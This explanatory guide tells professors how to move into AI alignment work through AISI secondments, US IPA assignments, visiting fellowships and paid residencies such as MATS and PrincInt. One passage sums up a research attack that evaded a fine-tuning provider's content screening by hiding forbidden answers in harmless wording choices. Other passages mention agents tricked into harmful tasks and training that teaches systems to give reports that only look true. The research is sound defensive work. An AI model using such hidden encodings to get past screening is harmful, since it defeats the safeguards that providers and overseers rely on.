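AISI started as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a team in the British government's technology department that set out to test the most advanced models. According to its first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), when the team's chair arrived in June the department had only one researcher with experience of such models, who had paused a PhD to join. By September the team had recruited more researchers and announced that two academics, Yarin Gal and David Krueger, would help direct or plan the work.

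Gal, who leads a machine-learning group at Oxford, became research director and remained an associate professor. Much of his earlier research was on uncertainty, including tools that warn users when a model's output is a guess. In government he founded the Safeguards team, which works on protections against the misuse of AI models.

Yarin Gal's profile on the website of his research group, OATML, lists several papers he wrote with AISI staff. One introduced AgentHarm, a set of 110 malicious tasks for AI agents in areas such as fraud and cybercrime. It measures whether an agent refuses a task and whether an agent tricked into complying can still carry it out. The second measurement matters because an attack is less dangerous if it leaves the agent too impaired to finish the task.

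Another paper dealt with fine-tuning, in which customers train a company's model further on their own examples. The company can screen each example for dangerous content. Gal and colleagues evaded this screening by using only harmless answers from the model itself and hiding information in small choices of wording. If one phrasing stands for "yes" and another for "no", the model can learn to give forbidden answers in this code, even though every example looks harmless. The attack worked on OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

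Gal also worked on a defence for models that anyone can download and modify. Christ Church's *Open-Source AI Safety* (2025), a news item from his Oxford college, reported that researchers from Oxford, AISI and the nonprofit EleutherAI had filtered harmful knowledge out of the training data, which made it harder to add that knowledge to a model later.

These results are mostly about people misusing AI, so they belong more to AI safety in general than to alignment. A professor who goes to a government institute is less free to choose a subject than one with a course buyout, because the institute needs answers to the government's questions.

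Gal continued his other research, and his group has since published on distant planets and new materials. He is now a professor at the University of Oxford and an expert adviser to AISI, which lists him as a former research director. It is unclear when he stepped down from that role. He kept his Oxford post throughout, so he had little to rebuild afterwards.

Krueger was already leading an alignment research group as an assistant professor at Cambridge when he helped the Taskforce plan its research before Britain's international AI safety summit in November 2023. Computer Weekly described his role as consultative, but CIFAR's *David Krueger* gives his former title as research director at AISI, so he may have taken on more after the summit. He has since moved to the University of Montreal and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, and received a CIFAR research chair in 2025, though the move may have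 been unrelated to his time in government. He still works on the risk of human extinction from AI, combining research with public advocacy, which would be awkward for a serving official.

Christopher Summerfield came from a more distant field, cognitive neuroscience. He is a professor at Oxford who studies how people learn and make decisions. Wadham College announced his appointment in January 2024 in *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute*. He leads AISI's work on AI's effects on society, which includes large experiments, published in *Science*, on how chatbots persuade people. His appointment is close to what OpenAI had in mind in 2019 when it argued that AI safety needed social scientists, although he already had experience in AI, having worked at DeepMind until 2023.

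Summerfield has kept both jobs for at least two years. The Institute for Ethics in AI's notice for its *Expert Insights Seminar*, scheduled for 4 March 2026, described him as a research director at AISI and the head of his Oxford laboratory. According to the University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* page, he also holds a research award from the Wellcome Trust, a large British funder of health research. A full-time post in London would have made it hard to run the laboratory that the award supports.

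It is unclear whether any of the three was formally on secondment. The Taskforce used that word for Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, but not for Gal or Krueger in the same report. Summerfield has also stayed longer than the two years that civil service guidance allows for a loan without open competition. He and Gal may instead have had part-time government contracts alongside their university jobs, though it is unclear how they divided their time.

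There may be no central count of professors seconded to AISI. When a member of parliament asked about secondments from a consulting firm, the minister, Clark (2025), replied in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* that the department's individual units arranged them and held the data.

### AISI's terms for academics

AISI's early terms suited a professor who wanted to try the work. Around May 2024, the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, advertised a post as a loan or secondment for 12 to 24 months, full-time or part-time.

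AISI asked for more when it advertised for research directors in August 2025, requiring them to stay for at least a year and spend three days a week in the London office. *Research Director* (2025) invited applications from the heads of academic laboratories as well as from industry, and said AISI "may be able to support secondments". Travelling to London three days a week is feasible from Oxford, about an hour away by train, but much harder for a professor with a laboratory in Edinburgh. Some other AISI staff can work from government offices in Edinburgh and several other cities.

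AISI also wanted its directors to have extensive experience of modern machine-learning research, typically five years or more. Most mathematicians and philosophers would not qualify, but they could still work with AISI from their universities. AISI's *Academic Engagement* describes a programme that connects its technical staff with outside academics. In late November 2026 AISI's *Careers* page listed no vacancies for researchers, so a professor who wanted to join would probably have had to write to AISI directly.

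Most of AISI's offers to technical staff are between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to *Misuse Red Team*, its 2026 advertisement for researchers and engineers. The upper part of that range is probably more than most British academics earn, but AISI pays much of these higher salaries as an allowance that doesn't count towards the pension. Someone on £145,000 has a base salary of £74,605, and AISI contributes 28.97% of that, about £21,600 a year, to their pension.

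A secondee on a university salary may not get the allowance or the civil service pension, and AISI warns that benefits may differ for secondees and part-time staff. A professor choosing between a secondment and a government contract therefore has to weigh the university pension and the right to return against the higher pay of the contract.

### The American route

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets US federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Under the Office of Personnel Management's guidance, *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, an assignment can be full-time, part-time or intermittent and can last up to two years. The agency can extend it for two more if both sides benefit.

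A professor who has served for four consecutive years must then return to the university for at least 12 months before starting another assignment. The regulations in eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006) treat assignments separated by 60 days or less as continuous service, so a short break does not reset the limit. OPM also tells agencies not to offer borrowed staff permanent jobs or use the Act to help them change careers. These rules make a return to the university much more likely than an open-ended leave at an AI company does. Bowman, for example, has already been at Anthropic for more than four years.

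The agency and the university negotiate who pays. The agency can cover all, some or none of the professor's pay, benefits, travel and relocation. OPM's principle is that whichever side benefits more should pay more, unless it can't afford to. Suppose a professor costs a university $250,000 a year in salary and benefits and spends half the week at an agency. The agency's half is worth $125,000. If the work is mainly testing AI models for the government, the agency should pay most of that $125,000, which the university could use to hire someone to teach.

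How the professor is paid depends on whether the assignment is a "detail" or an "appointment". On a detail, the professor remains a university employee for most purposes. According to guidance from the US General Services Administration (GSA), the university continues to pay them and its rules on holiday and sick leave still apply. If the federal job has a fixed grade whose minimum salary is higher than the professor's university salary, the agency pays the difference. On an appointment, the professor becomes a temporary federal employee, normally starts at the lowest rate for the grade and does not join a federal pension scheme. A detail is closer to a British secondment and usually better for a well-paid professor.

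Universities have their own procedures for secondments to government. The University of Michigan's *Federal Intergovernmental Personnel Agreements* policy calls for a written contract, under which the federal agency typically supervises the work and reimburses the university. The provost's office should approve in advance any terms that depart from university policy.

OPM advises that the agreement let the professor return to the same job, or to one with comparable pay, duties and seniority. But either the agency or the university can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible. A professor whose assignment ended in October might have no classes to teach until January, because the department had already found a replacement. The assignment also ends immediately if the university stops employing the professor.

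The Act is less useful for someone who wants to find out whether alignment suits them. OPM expects managers to start the process because their organisations need it, and says assignments that serve an employee's personal interests go against the programme's purpose. The professor must agree to go, but would first have to persuade an agency that it needed their skills. They must also have worked in a career position at an accredited American institution for at least 90 days, so a mathematician at the University of Toronto could not use the Act to work at a US agency.

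People on these assignments can lead projects and set deadlines, but they cannot carry out performance reviews or discipline federal staff. A professor with Gal's duties could therefore direct a team's research only if a permanent manager handled its personnel decisions.

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department and formerly called the US AI Safety Institute. As a federal body, it could borrow professors under the Act. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, may have been borrowed this way when he became a senior adviser to the institute in 2024. But a professor can also take unpaid leave and accept an ordinary temporary government job, and his title doesn't show which route he used. The regulations require a written agreement for every assignment under the Act, and the agency has to keep a copy, so its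 records would show whether he had one.

It is also uncertain whether CAISI has used the Act for anyone else. The law fits, but that does not show CAISI has used it, since OPM says that agencies do not take full advantage of the programme.

### Access, secrecy and political change

AISI's researchers can study several companies' models before release and have ample computing power. The Taskforce said in 2023 that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had committed to giving it deep access. A professor at AISI can check whether a weakness in one company's model also appears in its competitors' models, whereas a professor on leave at a company mostly sees that company's models. This is an advantage for research on testing, but it depends on the companies continuing to cooperate.

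Government researchers also have no product to sell. The Taskforce argued that a neutral party should run tests because AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework". The published attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service is some evidence that people close to AISI can report results that a company would not welcome. Theorists seldom need access to unreleased models, so they gain less from a government post, just as Aaronson gained less from his post at a company.

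AISI offers "opportunities to publish", which is weaker than a right to publish everything. Its misuse team shares findings with AI companies, British officials and other governments, and some of those findings could help attackers if they became public. US law forbids borrowed staff from disclosing confidential information. Before starting, an assistant professor who will need papers for promotion should therefore ask which results they can publish and who decides.

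Security vetting can exclude academics or limit what they work on. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, and not every role needs vetting. But the two lower levels of clearance it lists usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A professor who has just arrived from abroad might be hired but have no access to the most sensitive projects.

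Financial interests are another obstacle. US conflict-of-interest law bars borrowed staff from official work on matters in which they, their close family or an organisation they are connected with has a financial stake. A professor who holds shares in an AI company from a leave there might be unable to evaluate that company's models. In Britain, the Taskforce said its appointments would also be subject to government rules on later jobs, which can delay or restrict a move to a company that the official dealt with.

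Political change is harder to plan for. In February 2025 the British government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. AISI continued its alignment work, and that August it was advertising for someone to lead research on controlling AI systems. But a professor who joined in 2024 to study AI's effects on society could reasonably have wondered whether that work would continue.

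In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new government made a larger change by abolishing the technology department and moving AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take 12 months, or about three generations of the most advanced models. Being closer to the prime minister could give AISI more influence, but it may also make AISI more dependent on his support.

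AISI has lost senior people too. Geoffrey Irving, who had argued for bringing in researchers from other disciplines, is no longer its chief scientist. Jade Leung gave up her full-time role as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but remained as vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). There is some continuity at the top. Nate Burnikell, who signed a letter to Burnham in November as one of AISI's two directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026), had earlier worked with Gal on a study of attacks on AI agents.

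If a new government or director cancels the project, a seconded professor still has a university job to return to, but may no longer have access to the unreleased models or confidential records needed to finish the research.

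## Visiting places at research centres: Constellation, Meridian, ARC and Oxford

Visitors to a research centre usually keep control over what they study, while a professor on secondment to a government institute gives up some of it. However, visitors often have to bring their own salary. They can go to Constellation or the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in Berkeley, California; Meridian in Cambridge, England; or the Institute for Ethics in AI at the University of Oxford.

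### Constellation's Visiting Fellowship

Constellation is a nonprofit research centre where more than 100 AI safety researchers from companies, universities, governments and other nonprofits share an office. Its Visiting Fellowship lasts three to six months, and a new group starts each quarter. Constellation pays for travel and housing and serves lunch and dinner on weekdays. It expects fellows to be in the office at least three days a week on average and doesn't allow remote participation. Fellows otherwise set their own hours, and no activities are compulsory.

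Constellation fellows receive no stipend. In its May 2025 call for applications, Constellation described the ideal fellow as someone who already had funding and either a mentor or enough experience to direct their own work. A professor on a full-salary sabbatical fits that description well, but one on unpaid leave would need a grant to live on. If applicants tell Constellation that money is a barrier, it may help them find funding or arrange a paid residency. It doesn't publish what a residency pays or how often it offers one to fellowship applicants.

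Applicants should be working full-time on one of Constellation's focus areas or something closely related. These areas include technical safety, governance, forecasting and the moral status of AI systems. The rule excludes a number theorist who wants to divide their time between mathematics and alignment. It also excludes anyone in Petersen's position, with one course fewer to teach, and may also exclude someone like Aaronson, who kept part of his time for his university.

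It is less clear whether the rule excludes professors who have never worked on alignment and want to use the visit to start. In its 2025 call, Constellation asked fellows to "plan to be working full-time" on a focus area, which a newcomer on leave could do from the first day. The current wording suggests that applicants should already be doing the work, though Constellation encourages people who are unsure to apply. But it offers no course or assigned mentor, so a newcomer would probably learn more from a semester at MAISI.

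Fellows can spend at most six months at Constellation in any two years. A professor on a nine-month contract could spend two summers there without asking for leave, if Constellation accepted someone who taught for the rest of the year. The limit also prevents a visit from becoming an open-ended absence like Bowman's. Constellation hosts some shorter visits for people who cannot spare three months.

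### Levine and other visitors to Constellation

Few of the fellows Constellation has named came from faculty posts. Constellation's *Visiting Fellows* featured five from 2024, including the director of a research institute, a PhD student and a researcher at another safety nonprofit. The closest to an established academic was Sarah Schwettmann, a research scientist at MIT who works on automated ways to understand the internals of neural networks. She also co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for this, but no evidence links its founding to her visit.

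Aishwarya Saxena, a nuclear and environmental lawyer, used her fellowship to study how liability and insurance could push language model developers to act responsibly. Nuclear law has long used both to deal with rare but very expensive accidents, so she could apply what she already knew.

Lionel Levine, a professor of mathematics at Cornell University, is the clearest example of a faculty visitor. In a testimonial for Constellation, he says he had always wanted to belong to a team of very smart people giving their all to something meaningful, and that nowhere else had felt like that. Constellation doesn't say when he was there, for how long or under which scheme.

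Levine has taken up alignment. In October 2024 he spoke to mathematicians at the Newton Institute in Cambridge about what they could contribute to the field. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2024) used a model from probability theory, in which wandering particles fall asleep and wake one another, to show where language models reasoned well and where they failed. Open Philanthropy gave Cornell a grant of $342,645 for his work on alignment and safety (*Cornell University AI Safety Research*).

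Levine and four others at Cornell then developed *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff et al., 2025), a way to compare the values of language models. *EigenBench* starts with a written description of a value system and a set of scenarios. Several models respond to the scenarios and judge one another's responses. The researchers combine the judgements with EigenTrust, an existing method that gives more weight to judges that score highly themselves. If c_ij is the share of model i's trust that goes to model j, the scores t satisfy t_j = Σ t_i c_ij, summed over all judges i.

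Models with the same blind spot could raise one another's scores. Chang and colleagues compared the results with human judgements of the same models and found close agreement. The method also recovered the models' ranking on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, without using the correct answers. These checks make the method more credible, but agreement between today's models and a group of human judges does not guarantee that both are right about a more capable system.

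By spring 2026 Levine was mentoring four student projects in a mathematics and AI laboratory at Cornell. In one, students used EigenBench to build a public ranking of models. In another, they studied what motivates an AI agent trained to collect coins in a game. The agent may have learned to do something else that usually coincided with collecting coins, so the students looked for the smallest changes to its surroundings or training that would alter its behaviour. Levine has brought alignment into his own department, as funders hope the professors they support will do. But Cornell's description of the laboratory doesn't mention Constellation, and he may have turned to alignment before he went there.

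### Meridian

Meridian is more open than Constellation to researchers who have not yet changed fields. Its *Visiting Researcher* invitation for spring 2026 included people hoping to move into AI safety and heads of research groups who wanted to add it to their existing work. Visits last three to twelve months, so a professor could spend a full sabbatical year there.

Visitors get a desk, regular meetings with a research manager, chances to present their work and help with publication. The research manager keeps a project on track but may not know the science. That may be enough for a professor who has run projects for years, but a newcomer would also need someone to judge whether the research question is worth asking. Meridian promises advice from experienced researchers in its community, but it does not assign each visitor a supervisor.

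Meridian mentions neither a salary nor a fee. *Visiting Researcher*, a summary of the programme on an effective altruism opportunities board, directs people who need funding to a separate accelerator week. According to *AI Safety Research Accelerator*, Meridian covers participants' travel, accommodation and meals during that week, advises them on grant proposals and automatically considers them for a longer visit. It can also receive grants for people who have no university to receive them. Professors rarely need help receiving grants, but they could benefit from advice on what AI safety funders want.

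Meridian quotes two visitors from autumn 2025, Igor Ivanov and Dan Wilhelm, without giving a university affiliation for either. Ivanov says the visit expanded his network and his knowledge of AI safety. Wilhelm mentions help with writing grants, finding collaborators and publishing, and recommends the programme especially to independent researchers. Professors already get some of that help from their universities. Meridian has not publicly named a professor whose research changed after a visit.

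### ARC

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes visiting researchers year-round, typically for ten weeks. Most successful candidates have a strong background in a theoretical subject such as mathematics, physics or computer science. Experience with machine learning helps, but ARC does not require it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Paul Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, looks for mathematical ways to understand what happens inside neural networks. An earlier goal was to design training that rewards AI systems for honestly reporting what they believe. This is difficult because the people giving the rewards may be unable to tell a true report from one that only looks true. Ordinary training could then teach a system to say what people would accept.

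A pure mathematician can plausibly contribute to this work. According to MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, Jacob Hilton, ARC's executive director, has a doctorate in set theory, and his colleague George Robinson was a PhD student in algebraic number theory. But Hilton came from OpenAI and Robinson from his doctorate, so their examples don't show what happens to a professor who visits and then returns to their university. ARC has not named any visiting faculty.

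The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses visits as a trial for permanent jobs. Most of its team members first came as visitors, and it sets a much higher bar for hiring people directly. In an older call, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC offered visits of one to three months and expected to invite about half the visitors to stay. That is encouraging for someone who might resign a university post, but a professor who plans to return to theirs should ask early whether ARC would still want them.

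A ten-week visit fits into an American summer break. ARC doesn't currently publish its pay for visitors. In its older call, ARC listed salaries of $150,000 to $400,000 a year for most people but didn't specify whether visitors were on the same scale. If they were, ten weeks would have paid roughly $29,000 to $77,000. ARC was willing to discuss part-time or remote work. It paused hiring in January 2024, so a professor planning a year ahead can't assume that places will be available.

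### Oxford's visitors and fellows

Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has the most detailed rules for professors, but its work is the least related to alignment of the four, with much of its research on subjects such as privacy, law and trust. It looks for visitors whose work already fits its interests in AI ethics. A philosopher who writes about AI might therefore qualify, but curiosity about alignment would not be enough for a geometer.

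The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Visitor Programme Policy* requires Academic Visitors to have an established teaching or research post at another university, or a prestigious postdoctoral fellowship. Visitors stay for one to three terms and find their own funding. They pay the institute £600 a term or £2,000 for a calendar year, which is small compared with the cost of living in Oxford. They can attend seminars and use a shared desk and the university's libraries, but the institute provides no housing or supervision. Its director can waive the fee in a few cases, including for refugees and for people from low-income countries who cannot pay.

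The Institute for Ethics in AI's separate *Visiting Fellowship* offers more support. The institute plans to elect three established scholars a year, each for one term. They must have finished their doctorates at least five years earlier. Fellows get up to nine weeks of free accommodation, economy airfare and £500 for networking, but no stipend. The accommodation can include a fellow's family, which could decide whether a professor with children can go. Fellows must live in Oxford throughout the term and present their research, and the institute generally prefers people who would find it hard to come without its support.

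Oxford also has an Accelerator Fellowship, which pays £2,000 a month for six or twelve months, according to After School Africa's *Accelerator Fellowship Programme 2026*. That is well below a professor's salary, but fellows can work mostly from home and might be able to keep their jobs. The first group, announced in the University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme* (2025), included Cass Sunstein of Harvard Law School and Yuval Shany, a professor of international law. In March 2026 Shany co-wrote a post for the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog* about the constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude. A lawyer is well placed to study how to write such a document, which is an alignment question.

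The Visiting Fellows have mostly been people with an earlier interest in AI or ties to Oxford. Seth Lazar, the philosopher who leads the MINT lab, was a fellow from January to mid-March 2023, according to MINT Lab's *Visiting Fellow at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI*. He is also a Distinguished Research Fellow of the institute, as the MINT Lab notes. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Institute team* lists Alysia Blackham as a fellow in autumn 2025 and David Thorstad in summer term 2026. Thorstad, an assistant professor at Vanderbilt University, was a postdoc at Oxford from 2020 to 2023, according to MINT Lab's *David Thorstad*, so he probably needed fewer introductions than most visitors.

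There is no public account of how the Oxford term affected any of these fellows' research. The institute asks its visitors to report on what they gained, and publishing those reports would help other professors decide whether a term there would be worthwhile.

### The argument for being there

Constellation requires people to come to Berkeley because it thinks much of the most valuable discussion happens informally. Its 2025 call describes one researcher mentioning a project over lunch, another offering an idea or help, and the two soon working together. Constellation argues that a permanent office, unlike a conference, gives relationships time to develop. People who know each other well may find it easier to share a half-formed idea or tell a colleague that a project is a mistake.

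These reasons apply especially to newcomers. An experienced alignment researcher can follow colleagues' papers from anywhere, but researchers seldom explain in them which approaches they have abandoned and why. A mathematician could learn over lunch that a promising idea had already failed, and save several months. Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says in Constellation's *Network & Research* that talking to people at Constellation was essential to forming his views on the dangers of AI and which research to prioritise.

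Constellation also says that some papers exist only because their authors met there, but it does not name the papers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) thanks Constellation and FAR Labs, another shared office in Berkeley, for hosting some of its authors and providing an excellent research environment. But the paper also depended on a mentoring programme in Cambridge, England, which had set up the collaboration between some of the authors, and on funding from ARC.

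Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*, an advertisement for its paid programme, says that more than 80% of the first cohort moved into full-time jobs at AI safety organisations. Meridian says its visitors report getting more done in a few months there than in a year of working independently.

These people wanted to work on AI safety enough to apply and move, and the organisations then chose the applicants they thought most promising, so many of the Astra fellows might have found similar jobs anyway. They also had a stipend and a senior adviser, so we can't tell from their success how much the shared office contributed. A job at an AI safety organisation is also the wrong measure of success for a professor who plans to return to their university.

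Meridian doesn't say how many visitors it asked or how those visitors measured their accomplishments. A professor who stopped teaching for six months would probably get more research done at home too. A centre with more good applicants than desks could test the argument by choosing among the last few applicants by lottery, then comparing the research of everyone in the lottery two years later. None of the four centres has published such a comparison.

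Some researchers think support matters more than location. Meridian first advertised its visiting programme in early 2025, as a grant-writing programme for about 30 people. A commenter on the announcement argued that most graduates of the MATS training programme would gain more from longer programmes with good mentorship and six to twelve months of job security. The commenter gave Constellation's Visiting Fellowship as an example, although Constellation says the fellowship is not a job or a mentorship programme. The point about support is still a good one, because visitors who work near an expert are not entitled to much of the expert's time.

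People can also collaborate well at a distance once they know each other. Petersen met weekly with two alignment researchers while teaching at Niagara, and after returning to Rutgers, the philosopher Kirk-Giannini kept writing with people he had met in San Francisco. For a professor with a good network, a few weeks in Berkeley followed by regular calls might achieve most of what a six-month stay would. Someone who knows nobody in the field has more to gain from the longer visit.

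Being close to other alignment researchers may also have a drawback. Lau and Irving want outsiders because the field has tried so few approaches, but a newcomer who eats lunch every day with people already in the field may quickly adopt their priorities. Colleagues who steer a mathematician away from dead ends could also talk them out of an unusual idea that would have worked.

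## Paid residencies: MATS and PrincInt

A paid residency provides a salary as well as an office and colleagues, which removes the main drawback of a visiting position. MATS announced a well-paid residency in August 2026, and its first residents start in early 2027. PrincInt has supported researchers from other sciences for longer but pays less. Some of them already had faculty posts or long research records before they arrived.

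### The terms of the MATS Residency

MATS is a nonprofit known for training newer researchers. Its usual fellowship pays them $6,400 a month to work with mentors for 12 weeks. Ryan Kidd of MATS described the weaknesses of this format in a comment on a Manifund funding request from PIBBSS, as PrincInt was then called. Kidd wrote that "connectors", researchers who link abstract theory to experiments and sometimes start a new line of research, ideally need 12 to 24 months to develop. The MATS programme lasted only 10 weeks at the time, with an optional four-month extension, and Kidd noted that it chose people to suit its mentors' preferences rather than for their own ideas.

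The Residency removes both limits, since residents stay for 6 to 24 months and pursue their own research. According to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*, they earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year before tax, depending on seniority, experience and the local cost of living, plus health insurance, a retirement plan, a conference budget and up to $25,000 for relocation, which can cover a partner and children. MATS sets no fixed cap on computing power but provides only what the research needs. That could matter a lot to a mathematician or philosopher, whose department is unlikely to have a budget for experiments on large models.

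Residents must spend at least a third of their time, or about four months of a one-year residency, at a MATS office in London, Berkeley or Washington, DC, and can move between the three. A professor with a family might do most of that in one summer and the rest in short trips, if MATS allows residents to group their days that way. Constellation's weekly attendance rule makes that harder.

MATS refers to its residents as employees, which could be a problem for professors on sabbatical. If their university limits outside pay, as Michigan does, they would probably have to take unpaid leave instead of a sabbatical to accept the full MATS salary. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* invites established academics to use a supported sabbatical of up to two years, but they would normally need another kind of leave for anything beyond one year.

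The work is normally full-time. MATS may let academics on sabbatical participate part-time, deciding case by case. This would suit someone who, like Aaronson, still has a research group to run, but it does not seem to cover professors teaching a normal load.

### Who the Bridge track is for

MATS will take up to 30 residents a year, in three intakes and across three tracks. Anchor is for people who already know AI safety well and want a long staff research job. Incubation is for founders of new research agendas or organisations. Bridge is for professors from other fields, senior researchers from industry, recent PhDs who would otherwise take a postdoc, and MATS alumni who temporarily can't join a leading AI company. MATS hasn't said how many places each track will get. If it divided them equally, Bridge would have about ten a year, and professors might fill only a few of those.

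MATS names epidemiology, liability law, labour economics and philosophy among the fields applicants may come from. It asks that they already have a research record and need to redirect their work. It expects Bridge applicants to lack contacts, time to learn the field, or a visible record in AI safety. A grant may better suit people who lack only money or computing power.

MATS is looking for professors "committed to reorienting their focus", so a geometer who wants to find out whether alignment suits them is a weaker candidate than one who has already decided. The undecided geometer might do better at MAISI, where the semester begins with teaching. Still, the shortest residency is six months, and a professor who changes their mind at the end of it can go home having lost little more than they would at MAISI.

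According to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*, Bridge applicants submit a research plan and explain how the work would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what their previous research contributes, and where they want to be afterwards. The application may be hard for newcomers to alignment, who have to write the plan before the orientation that would help them write a good one.

MATS also asks applicants what they would do if it turned them down. The question is sensible, because it is hard to tell how many of the philosophers in the Center for AI Safety's fellowship would have worked on AI anyway. But a professor who would spend a paid sabbatical on alignment regardless has a reason to play that down, because paying them a salary may look like a poor use of money.

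The timetable suits people in industry better than academics. Applications for the first intake closed on 31 October 2026. MATS planned to hold interviews and paid work tests in the first week of December and make final offers at the end of the month, for a start in early 2027. Most departments have assigned their spring classes by the time those offers go out, though flexible start dates may help. The next application window opens in March 2027. If MATS takes as long over that intake, offers will arrive around July, which is also late for the autumn timetable. Professors may therefore want to get provisional approval for leave before applying.

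### A Bridge resident's path

Each resident agrees on an individual plan with MATS staff within two weeks of starting, according to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*. The plan sets out the schedule of research blocks and the support the resident needs. Newcomers in the Bridge track begin with an orientation week on AI safety and a "Translation Sprint".

MATS gives no details of the sprint, but it is presumably meant to turn existing expertise into a question about AI. An epidemiologist, for example, might want to apply models of infection to harmful instructions that spread between AI agents. Multi-agent safety is one of MATS's main interests. The epidemiologist would have to work out which assumptions still hold. A model designed for people who infect one another through chance contact could give badly wrong answers, because an agent can pass on a text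 word for word and its operator may be able to disconnect it immediately. Somebody who knows AI agents could point out these differences in an afternoon.

A research block normally lasts 12 weeks, though the first can be six to eight weeks if the timing is urgent. At the end of each block, the resident submits a summary of the work done, the evidence produced and the aims for the next block. A panel of MATS staff and outside advisers reviews the summary and looks for evidence others can inspect, because a written update alone is not enough. A two-year residency would include about eight reviews.

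Between reviews, the resident decides when to share work and whom to consult. MATS calls its advisers "a resource, not a line of oversight" and accepts that some projects will miss their original goals. However, the advisers can recommend whether support should continue, and MATS says continued funding goes to select projects. It is unclear whether a bad review can end a residency early. If it can, a professor might have no classes to go back to, as with a secondment that ends early. A professor could reasonably ask for guaranteed pay for the full period of leave.

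Twelve weeks is also short for theoretical work in a new field. Even Gallow, working with familiar methods, needed longer than that to produce a first draft. At a newcomer's first review, the reviewers may have little more to judge than a well-chosen question and some failed attempts to answer it.

### Placement help for someone who already has a job

Bridge residents can use a Placement Desk, which offers career development and referral letters, tracks opportunities, and connects residents with employers, collaborators and research opportunities. Most of this is useful to people looking for a new job. MATS does not mention returning to a university among the outcomes it helps with, but does not rule it out either. It invites academics to use a sabbatical to redirect their research, and applicants can name their own department when asked where they want to be afterwards.

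A professor returning to a university needs different things from the desk. Introductions to collaborators would help someone with no alignment colleagues at home. A referral letter might help in a promotion case, although committees tend to give more weight to letters from senior scholars in the candidate's own discipline. Introductions to employers could cause trouble, since a professor who took a job instead of returning from sabbatical might have to repay the university.

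The most useful help might be with raising money for an alignment group at home, as Aaronson did after his leave. MATS lists fundraising support for Incubation residents but not Bridge residents. A professor could still ask for it when drawing up the individual plan.

After the residency, everyone gets another four to eight weeks of light research management to complete unfinished work, and keeps access to the MATS community. For a professor, those weeks may overlap with the first weeks back teaching.

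The Residency has no results yet, and the record of MATS's other programmes is a poor guide to how it will work for professors, because few participants in those programmes had a tenured post to go back to. The record does show that MATS can choose and train people for careers in AI safety. More than 630 researchers have taken part, and alumni have written over 220 papers and helped to found organisations such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception.

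### PrincInt's affiliate programme

PrincInt started from the idea that studying intelligent behaviour in nature and society, from ant colonies to legal systems, could help make AI safe. It first ran three-month fellowships. In late 2023, PrincInt, then called PIBBSS, invited researchers to become affiliates for six months, with a possible extension to a year, on a salary of $5,000 a month. It was open to part-time work and offered to support people who wanted to keep their current research positions. For a professor, this was in some ways a better offer than a residency that requires full-time leave.

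PrincInt later improved its terms. Its *Affiliate Program* lists pay of $6,000 to $10,000 a month at full-time rates, with more for exceptional candidates, and no longer requires previous experience in AI safety. Affiliates need deep knowledge of their own field and an understanding of the problem it could solve. A professor who split the week evenly between the university and the programme would receive $5,000 a month at the top of the normal range, which could replace a good part of the lost university salary.

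PIBBSS asked little of its affiliates beyond a quarterly report on their progress and plans, and attendance at research retreats about four times a year. Affiliates could live anywhere. They typically got a call every two weeks with a staff member who knew their work, help with computing costs and conferences, and an office if they wanted one. PIBBSS had found that senior theorists often struggle to enter alignment without experience of programming machine-learning experiments, so it also paired them with engineers who had that experience.

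By March 2026, PrincInt was not actively enrolling new affiliates, though it accepted general applications to consider when the programme expands. It has given no reason, but cost may be a factor. PIBBSS had estimated that an affiliate cost about $50,000 for six months and a fellow about $30,000 for three, and in January 2025 it said it would spend extra donations on more fellows before more affiliates. In 2026 PrincInt advertised other programmes, including a summer fellowship in London at $4,000 a month plus housing support, and two-year postdoctoral posts with the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. PrincInt's *Apply to the inaugural PIBBSS Winter Research Fellowship* advertised a programme of about three months in Cape Town, from November 2026 to February 2027.

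### Rosas, Shai and two professors on the fellowship

Fernando Rosas was a lecturer at the University of Sussex with more than 125 journal articles when he became an affiliate. He had studied communications networks before moving to complex systems and computational neuroscience. He told PIBBSS that when he first looked at AI, he saw engineers building ever larger models, heard vague talk about policy, and did not know how to start the work he wanted to do. At a PIBBSS retreat in March 2024, he found people trying to understand rigorously how deep learning works. A five-day workshop that month brought together physicists who study information and AI safety researchers.

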